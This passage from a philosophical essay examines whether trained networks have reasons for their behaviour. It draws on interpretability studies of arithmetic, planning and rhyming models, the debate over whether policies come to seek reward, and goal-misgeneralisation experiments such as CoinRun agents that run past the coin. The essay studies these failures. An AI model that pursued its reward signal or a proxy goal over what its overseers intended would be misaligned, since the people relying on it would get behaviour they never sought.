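Even when the averages match, selection depends on what happened to variants that existed, while a slope describes what would happen if a weight were slightly different. A weight can therefore change because of an alternative the network has never tried. But later steps will tend to reverse the change if it raises the error, so its actual effects still help to explain why it lasts.

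Reinforcement learning is closer to selection in this respect, because the reward follows actions the policy has taken. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is useful for bringing about.

### Whose reason is it?

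People choose what a network's training rewards, whereas nobody chose survival as the standard for cuckoos. If an engineer gave A a reward of 1 because she wanted the policy to pick A, she had the reason for the policy's preference in mind, so that reason is not free-floating, even though the policy doesn't represent it.

Most training is less direct. Suppose engineers want a robot to tidy a room, and they give it a point whenever a camera detects something falling into the bin. The robot learns to pick up anything pale and crumpled, because such things were nearly always waste paper in the training rooms.

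| Layer of purpose | In the robot's case | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers intended | A tidy room | Ask them |
| What the score rewarded | Things falling into the bin | Read the scoring program |
| What the weights came to do | Pick up pale, crumpled things | Test the robot on new objects |

The layers can differ even when the designers are careful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. The engineers want the bin filled only as a means to a tidy room, but their scoring rewards filling it as if that were the aim.

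The engineers had the first two layers in mind, but they may never have thought about pale, crumpled things. The reason for that habit could therefore be free-floating, even though the reason for the score is not. Similarly, Fodor's grandmother bred zinnias for their price and did not think about their roots.

Unlike natural selection, the training program calculates a number for the effect of changing a weight and uses it to adjust the weight. This difference could suggest that the program represents the reason even if no person does, but the number encodes very little. It may encode that raising a certain weight would raise the score, but not that the weight responds to crumpled shapes or that crumpled things were usually paper.

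Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, apply Dennett's term to policies learned by reinforcement. In one of their simulations, an agent needs a knife to kill and eat a chicken, but another animal eats the chicken at once if it sees the agent pick up the knife. The agent has to get rid of that animal first. They compare this with the cuckoo, and note that an agent can be oblivious to the rationale for what it has learned. The comparison works for the agent, but somebody programmed the animal to behave that way, so the people who built the simulation probably knew the reason all along.

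Engineers' purposes might also give functions to parts of a network that the engineers know nothing about. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for something. A component's function is then whatever it does to help the system serve that purpose. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but according to the paper, forming plates was still the minerals' function because it served the Romans' purpose for the concrete. The paper uses the case against Hurshman (2024), who argues that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from engineers who have no beliefs about how those parts work.

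This is a reasonable way to decide when a component is failing its users, but it doesn't always explain why the component exists. If a company starts using an old model for a new job, the new function can't explain weights that training had already fixed, just as telling the time doesn't explain how Cummins's stone got into the mosaic. A new use can begin to explain a product once its makers adapt it to that use. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy that its makers then optimised for play. Language models likewise start by predicting text, and further training adapts them to answering questions and giving advice.

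### Two features that always agree

The designers' intentions may also not determine which features of the input a network is "for" using. Suppose a policy decides whether to pick a fruit, and picking a ripe one earns a reward of 1. The policy receives two inputs, whether the fruit is red and whether it is soft. In training, every ripe fruit is red and soft, so both inputs are 1. The policy multiplies each input by its own weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability with the same formula as before.

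Both weights start at 0, and the policy picks half the ripe fruit. The inputs are equal, so both slopes are 0.25. After one step both weights are 0.25, their total is 0.5, and the policy picks 62% of the ripe fruit. Every later step also raises both weights equally, so when their total reaches 2, each weight is 1 and the policy picks 88% of the ripe fruit.

Other pairs of weights with the same total would have earned exactly the same reward in training, but they would handle unfamiliar fruit differently:

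| Weights for red and soft | Picks red, soft fruit | Picks red, hard fruit | Picks green, soft fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| 0 and 2 | 88% | 50% | 88% |

Nothing in the training data favours one row over another. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes Fodor's version of the problem, about flies and small dark things. Sober's reply to Fodor, that selection is for whichever property caused the success, doesn't separate redness from softness, because both weights had the same effect of making the policy more likely to pick a ripe fruit. Training selected for picking ripe fruit, and there is no further fact about whether it selected for using redness or for using softness.

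Even if the person who gave the rewards had looked only at colour, that wouldn't settle which feature the policy ought to rely on. The weights depend on the inputs and the rewards, and both would have been the same if the person had looked at softness instead. Engineers can show the policy a hard red fruit to find out which feature it relies on, but not which one it ought to rely on. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong one of two such features.

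### Does a policy seek its reward?

Reward explains why a trained policy behaves as it does, but the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward is not generally the policy's goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Reinforcement learning won't generally produce such agents, Turner argues, because reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever led to it.

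The essay describes a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the habits that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button presses. If it wants rubbish in bins, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would make the robot care about buttons.

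Some theorems guarantee that a learning program will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume the program tries everything. Turner replies that an agent doing this in the real world would soon destroy itself. Real training therefore leaves many options untried, possibly including the button.

Turner also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it didn't produce animals whose overriding aim is to leave as many as possible. If a policy gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then according to Turner training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. In Sober's terms, some of this is selection *of* and not selection *for*, but Turner's argument still holds, because policies that earn the same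 reward do equally well in training, whatever they are pursuing.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, objected in the comments on the essay. He expects a policy that chooses whatever will bring reward to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Failing to try some options would protect the task-focused policy only if reward matched the task perfectly, which it rarely does. Christiano also thinks the comparison with people is weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward.

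In the fruit example, if reward and the completed task always go together, training can't distinguish a policy that seeks reward from one that seeks to complete the task. If the two diverge in 2 of every 100 cases, a policy that seeks reward gets slightly more of it. Those few cases also gain influence as training goes on, because the policy soon handles the other 98 well and changes little in response to them. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, made a similar point about small mismatches between reward and other aims. The researcher Steve Byrnes replied that slightly higher reward might still not be decisive, because other parts of the training process can favour the policy that gets less.

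The essay's scope is narrower than its title suggests, because a note Turner added in 2023 limits it to methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives. Turner accepts in the essay that a program built to plan for maximum reward would pursue reward. The essay also leaves open what happens to language models, which are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that such a model already has. Turner now accepts this, and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

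Turner is right that "this behaviour aims at reward" does not follow from "reward produced this behaviour". That inference confuses a free-floating rationale with a reason the system represents. But as Christiano's objection shows, some policies could still aim at reward, and only evidence about a particular policy can settle whether it does.

### Functions from learning

Many philosophers who think that functions come from history don't require a population of competitors. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues against using these philosophers' theories for AI, but it cites Nicholas Shea and Justin Garson for the idea that a function can come from a process that stabilises something, such as learning from feedback. On this view, a policy with one weight can have a function.

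In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to language models. They ask whether a model trained only on text can have internal states that are about dogs or rainstorms and not just about words. To be about a thing, they say, a state must carry information about it, perhaps indirectly through what people have written, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information.

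Their main argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training favours accurate answers, success depends on how the world is, and states persist because they help to produce true answers. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position, because tracking it improves the predictions.

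An early version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), was more tentative about whether training counts as selection. It pointed out that the answer may not matter, because on Shea's theory learning can provide the necessary history without selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is more direct, and compares trained weights with evolved structures that encode the functions for which selection favoured them.

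Critics mostly accept that training shapes a model's states but deny that it connects them to the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that selection isn't enough, because the resulting functions must also concern particular things in the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, points out that selection-based theories gained their credibility from the case of animals, which selection had shaped to feed and flee. Selection shapes language models to produce suitable language, and their history is connected to the world through the people who rate their answers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that, before fine-tuning, a model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe.

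There is a good argument for the last claim. A rater can reward only what seems true to the rater, so "true" and "believed by the rater" are like red and soft. The rewards can't separate the two when they coincide, and the rater rewards the belief when they differ. But when raters check their facts, the truth helps cause their beliefs, which makes it an earlier step in the same causal chain. Choosing one step as "the" function is then partly a matter of convention, as it was for Okasha's plankton.

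This dispute is about what a model's states represent. Whichever side is right, a state can have a rationale if it persisted because it improved the score. That rationale may be hard to put into words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could track "alien" features, which help with prediction or reward but don't match any human concept.

### Features that the score doesn't explain

Training also leaves by-products, as evolution does. In the fruit example, suppose the weight for redness happens to start at 1 and the weight for softness at −1. The total is still 0, so the policy again begins by picking half the ripe fruit. Each step adds the same amount to both weights, so they stay 2 apart. When the total reaches 2, the weights are 2 and 0, and the policy depends only on colour. The rewards explain why the total rose, but only the random starting weights explain why the policy ignores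 softness.

The optimiser can have a similar effect. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the inputs record softness as 0.1 instead of 1. Under plain gradient descent, the weight for softness grows a tenth as fast and multiplies an input a tenth as large, so redness supplies about 99% of the total. With the same data and rewards, Adam makes the two weights grow equally, because it divides each weight's steps by the usual size of its slopes. Redness then supplies only about 91%. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) reports a finding by Caples and Renaud that the choice of optimiser affects the internal representations of real models, even though a finished model no longer uses the optimiser.

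Engineers often also penalise large weights, usually based on their squares. The squares of 2 and 0 add up to 4, while those of 1 and 1 add up to 2, so the penalty pushes the policy towards using both features. Byrnes gave this as an example of how training can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

A network's architecture, the arrangement of its connections, can also produce abilities that training never rewarded. Many image-recognition networks apply the same weights to every part of a picture, so they may recognise a fruit in the top corner even if none appeared there in training. This ability is a by-product of training on other parts of the picture, but it also has a represented reason, because engineers chose the architecture partly to produce it.

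Grimmer describes a formula by Frank (2025) that helps to keep these influences apart. It divides each change in a learning or evolving system into four parts:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

In the fruit example, the force is the slope of the reward. The metric is how readily each weight responds, which differs between Adam and plain gradient descent. The penalty on large weights is part of the bias, and the randomness in which actions are sampled from the policy is part of the noise. A rationale has to come from the force. If one of the other parts accounts for a feature, the feature may still be useful, but its usefulness doesn't explain why it is there.

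Biologists can seldom rerun evolution to separate such causes, but engineers can repeat training from new random weights. If the fruit policy relied on colour in some runs and on softness in others, the rewards can't have required either. If it relied on colour every time, the rewards might be responsible, but so might the optimiser or how the inputs record softness, since these were also the same in every run. The engineers would have to change them one at a time. If recording softness as 1 instead of 0.1 made the preference for colour disappear, the preference was a by-product of how the inputs recorded softness.

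## What do a network's internal workings show about its reasons?

Researchers can't examine the cuckoos that first evicted eggs, but they can read, copy and alter the numbers that make up a trained network. They can record every value the network computes during a task, change one and run the task again. This lets them test directly whether an inner state encodes a reason and helps produce the behaviour.

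To find out what a network encodes, researchers often use a probe. They record the network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce, for many inputs, then train a very simple program to predict some fact from those numbers alone. The probe can succeed by learning to work out the fact rather than reading it from the activations, so researchers also test how well it does with only the raw input. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another check, a control task with random labels. A probe that learns the random labels as well as the real ones is probably memorising.

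Researchers test which parts of a network help produce a behaviour by interfering with them. They can remove a part, for example by setting its activations to zero, and see what the network can no longer do. They can also use activation patching, which replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input, and see whether the behaviour changes to match that input.

The fruit-picking policy shows why a probe isn't enough. One version had a weight of 2 for redness and 0 for softness. A probe could read softness perfectly from this version, because softness is one of the policy's inputs, but changing the softness wouldn't change what the policy picks.

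### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed the internal workings of a small network they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. Here, totals wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

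Days of the week work the same way, with 7 in place of 113. If Sunday is 0 and Saturday is 6, then four days after Friday is 5 + 4 = 9, which wraps round to 2, or Tuesday. If the days are spaced evenly round a circle, each day is a seventh of a turn, and adding days means adding angles.

The network stores an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. It turns each input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the angle for one unit. These values rise and fall in waves as *a* increases. The network then combines the values for its two inputs according to a standard identity:

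cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For Friday plus four days, *w* is about 51.4°. The cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, with a product of 0.20. The sines are −0.97 and −0.43, with a product of 0.42. Subtracting the second product from the first gives −0.22, the cosine of Tuesday's angle. A similar identity gives the sine.

The network uses these results to give every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The right answer makes the angle zero, which gives the highest possible score, 1. But wrong answers can score almost as high, so the network adds up the scores from several waves that go round the circle at different speeds. The table shows the scores for Friday plus four days.

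| Answer | One turn a week | Two turns | Three turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Monday or Wednesday | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Sunday or Thursday | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| Friday or Saturday | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Modulo 113, any single wave would give the right answer a score of 1 and two wrong answers a score of 0.998. The network used five waves, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles as the input goes from 0 to 113. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

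Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five waves from the output scores made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. They also found formulas, each using a single wave speed, that closely matched the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those activations with the formulas' values didn't change the network's accuracy.

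### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks may add in a different way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method described above the "Clock". It requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which a network can do with attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the input influences the rest. Networks with fixed attention can't multiply in this way, and the paper reports that they used another method, which it calls the "Pizza".

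The Pizza method finds the point midway between the two inputs on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6, so the direction reveals the sum. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formulas for the scores reflect this:

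Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero for opposite numbers. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, and 91.4% when they let it use three.

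The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%, so someone who tested only the Clock formula might have accepted it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap. Each formula's waves explained 81% of the variation in artificial scores made with the other formula.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two kinds of network differ in this way. They studied hundreds of networks, plus a Clock and a Pizza published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the first layer of neurons arranged the inputs in nearly the same way, on a disc like the Pizza's. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

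The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* seem to contradict this. They scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a measure for which Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 for a Clock and 0.17 for a Pizza. But a high score only means that a network's outputs depend little on the difference between the two inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe another arrangement, neither Clock nor disc, that also largely avoids this dependence, so a high score doesn't establish that a network is a Clock.

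He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, add that single neurons give noisy answers, and that combining many of these answers, as in a vote, cancels the noise. They say earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons' contributions combine. Researchers agree that these networks use waves, but after nearly four years they still disagree about how the networks combine them, even though these networks are among the simplest.

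### Is trigonometry the network's reason?

The network's activations encode some of the ingredients of the trigonometry, such as cos(*wa*), and the network fails without them. But nothing in it encodes the identity that makes the method work. The weights combine the values in roughly the right way, and the identity explains why this gives correct sums. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that a network needn't implement the formula literally, and that analysts look for internal variables that behave like its ingredients.

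The identity therefore belongs to a free-floating rationale. Nanda and colleagues wanted correct sums and discovered the trigonometry only afterwards.

The history of training complicates this rationale. The network had already memorised the training pairs, so getting them right doesn't explain why it later switched to trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues found that the switch depended on a penalty on large weights, or some similar pressure, because the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Training for correct answers explains why the network has some method for the training pairs, but its use of trigonometry is largely due to the penalty. Its success on the other 70% of pairs is a by-product, since training never scored them.

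There need not be a reason why the network uses 14 turns rather than 15. In the networks that He and colleagues studied, the random starting weights determined which wave frequency came to dominate each neuron during training.

The analyst supplies the language of circles and angles, and also simplifies. A formula with five waves explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. This is still a real pattern by Dennett's test, because five wave speeds and five weights capture most of the variation in about 1.4 million scores.

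*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats the switch as a move from memorising to "principled understanding". That is too generous by the standard in *Kinds of Minds*, which requires an agent to be able to apply a reason elsewhere. The network can use its knowledge only to add two numbers modulo 113.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

Language models that have learned arithmetic from ordinary text use a less tidy method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave the model problems such as 226 − 68, replaced one part's activations at a time with those from a different problem, and recorded how much the answer shifted. The parts that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each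 layer's neurons, were enough.

Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Suppose that two more neurons, invented for this example, are also active. One raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and the other raises the scores of answers between 140 and 165. The correct answer, 158, is then the only one whose score all three neurons raise, although none of them subtracts 68 from 226.

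Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got many of the covered problems right because other rules also favoured the right answer.

Saying "the model is subtracting" predicts its correct answers but not when it will go wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more neurons whose rules applied than the problems it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's score a little less.

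Each rule can have its own narrow rationale, which is that it made the correct next word more likely in certain cases. Dennett expected evolution to favour lists of narrow rules where they suffice, and training seems to have favoured them here.

Saved copies of a model from different stages of training provide evidence about this history, as living ancestors would for a biologist. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B. It already relied mainly on partial rules at the earliest stage at which it was good at arithmetic, and it gradually acquired more of its final rules. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

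Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. (Asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one.)

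A partial rule can have many uses. The part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that handles "6 plus 9" was also active when the model had to work out the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared, to complete an academic citation. When the researchers replaced that part with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can use this knowledge in a wider range of tasks than the modular-addition network can use its trigonometry.

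### Plans for pushing boxes

Some networks represent their actions several steps before taking them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A box pushed into a corner may be stuck there, so planning ahead helps. The agent's designers hadn't given it a separate model for predicting the results of its moves.

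Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether and in which direction it would push a box off the square. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the raw board. Their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was still working out a plan.

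They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To alter the agent's plan, they changed its activations to encode "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after random changes of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | After random changes | Agent pushes a box the long way | After random changes |
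|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, perhaps because anything that stops the agent from taking the short route leaves it with the long one. Each figure comes from 200 levels that were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, but the differences are mostly large.

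The agent therefore represents part of the reason for a push, because one of its inner states encodes the later pushes that make this one worthwhile, and that state guides what the agent does. This doesn't establish that the agent represents why boxes should be on targets. Dickinson's goal criterion would require a further test, in which getting a box onto a target lost its value to the agent.

### Planning a rhyme

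Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, activity for possible rhymes sometimes appears before it starts the second line. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" had already appeared at the line break. Because a language model produces one word at a time, it could also write a couplet by choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line.

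When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model changed the words in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also inserted patterns for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. The "rabbit" pattern is thus a represented reason for the earlier word "like", since it stands for the word to come and helps produce the words that lead to it.

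In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as planning only if an inner state both causes a later word and shapes the words before it. A simple case is writing "an" because the next word will be "accountant". They found that this ability grows with size in Qwen-3 models. When completing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

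In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show how misleading a probe can be here. In the largest models of three families, their probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They then took activations from a poem whose first line ended in "fear" and put them into a poem whose first line ended in "fright", to see whether the second line would rhyme with "fear" instead. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position, averaged over five such pairs.

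| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other two used the last word of the first line instead, and the information at the line break may have been copied there without being used later. All three can write rhymes, so the finished poems wouldn't show this difference. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is the largest of the three.

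A similar pattern appears outside rhyme. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models encode the broader category a thing belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often readable from inside the model, but changing the corresponding activations had little effect on its output.

### What a neat account can miss

Researchers tend to publish the cases they can explain. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model does. They traced the steps in a simplified replacement for the model, then checked the main ones in the model itself. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the replacement may have lacked a pattern for the planned word.

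Nikankin and colleagues calculated the 96% figure for arithmetic only from problems that the model had answered correctly, so it doesn't imply that they had explained 96% of the model's arithmetic. They also chose the types of rule themselves, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the match was better than 60%. They acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a model in this way. The knock-out experiments partly address this worry, because removing the neurons for a rule did the most damage where the rule applied.

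Interfering with a network can also mislead, because a part can contribute to a behaviour even if removing it alone makes no difference. When Ma and Rui replaced the output of one attention head (a small unit that moves information between words) in Gemma-3-27B, they saw no measurable effect on the rhyme. Replacing the outputs of five heads together changed the rhyme in 46% of cases.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a model may respond to an activation they insert even if it doesn't use that activation in normal operation. Ma and Rui accept that their experiments don't rule this out for Gemma-3-27B. Suppressing a pattern the model produced itself, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", gives better evidence that the model was using it.

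## Can a policy's goal be read off its behaviour?

Taking a network apart is slow, so people usually judge what a policy is trying to do by watching it act. Experiments with a simple video game called CoinRun show how this can mislead. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. An agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

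The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. If they had started running into monsters, that would have been a loss of skill.

### Coin, wall or right?

Someone who had watched only the training levels could have described the goal in at least three ways:

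| Possible goal | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Coin elsewhere and end wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes through the wall |

To distinguish "move right" from "reach the end wall", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got that far, so "move right" fits its behaviour best. But "reach the end wall" better fits the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to adjust the agent's moves. They were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and about the same whether or not a coin was visible. Anyone who had inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted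 the wrong behaviour.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was trying to get the coin. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

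Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better than the crude program only because it had learned to avoid monsters. Langosco and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent still missed the coin less often, so the coin may have attracted the agent a little.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires a policy to earn low reward in the new setting but doesn't define "low". Whether 59% is low depends on what we compare it with.

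The agent's apparent goal differs from the rationale for its behaviour. Moving right became a habit because it led to the coin, the only source of reward. That is still the habit's rationale in the new levels, even where moving right misses the coin.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows the same difference. Agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. The rationale for collecting keys was that they open chests, but the agents kept collecting them when extra keys were useless, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

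### How predictable is the wrong goal?

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that carry over to new settings, and some other goal must be correlated with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so we can't use them to predict which goal a policy will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect policies to favour goals that are simpler to detect or that give more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests.

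Even a simple choice by a trained agent can be hard to predict. Researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This counts as misgeneralisation only if the researchers meant it to look for lines, and the training didn't distinguish that goal from looking for yellow things.

More varied training helps. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place, agents were much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The same approach worked less well in a maze where the target was always near the top right corner, because agents kept heading for the corner until the target's position varied over quite a large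 area.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved when ordinary training can produce a policy with the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner earns an average of 0.99, when the best possible is 1. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best, it can stop at this one. If the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of the mazes after training, the policy earns an average of only 0.10.

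The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, 2% of levels made a large difference even though an agent that ignored them would have lost very little reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend choosing training levels by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a level. A program looks for the levels with the highest regret and trains the policy on those. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the program will pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that a policy which nearly minimises its worst regret does nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, methods of this kind reduced misgeneralisation compared with ordinary training but didn't eliminate it. The guarantee requires that training can include levels where pursuing the different goals leads to different behaviour, and that the reward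 in those levels is correct.

### Maximising a reward or minimising its negative

Moving the coin separates goals only if we assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. An agent that runs past a coin might want the coin and be very bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on this assumption. They divide a policy into a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the scores into actions:

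policy = planner(reward)

For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that maps the reward to the policy, such as one that outputs that policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Suppose a coin is to the agent's right, and the agent goes right. Two opposite descriptions fit:

| Planner | Score for going right | Score for going left | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
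| Picks the highest score | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Picks the lowest score | −1 | 0 | Right |

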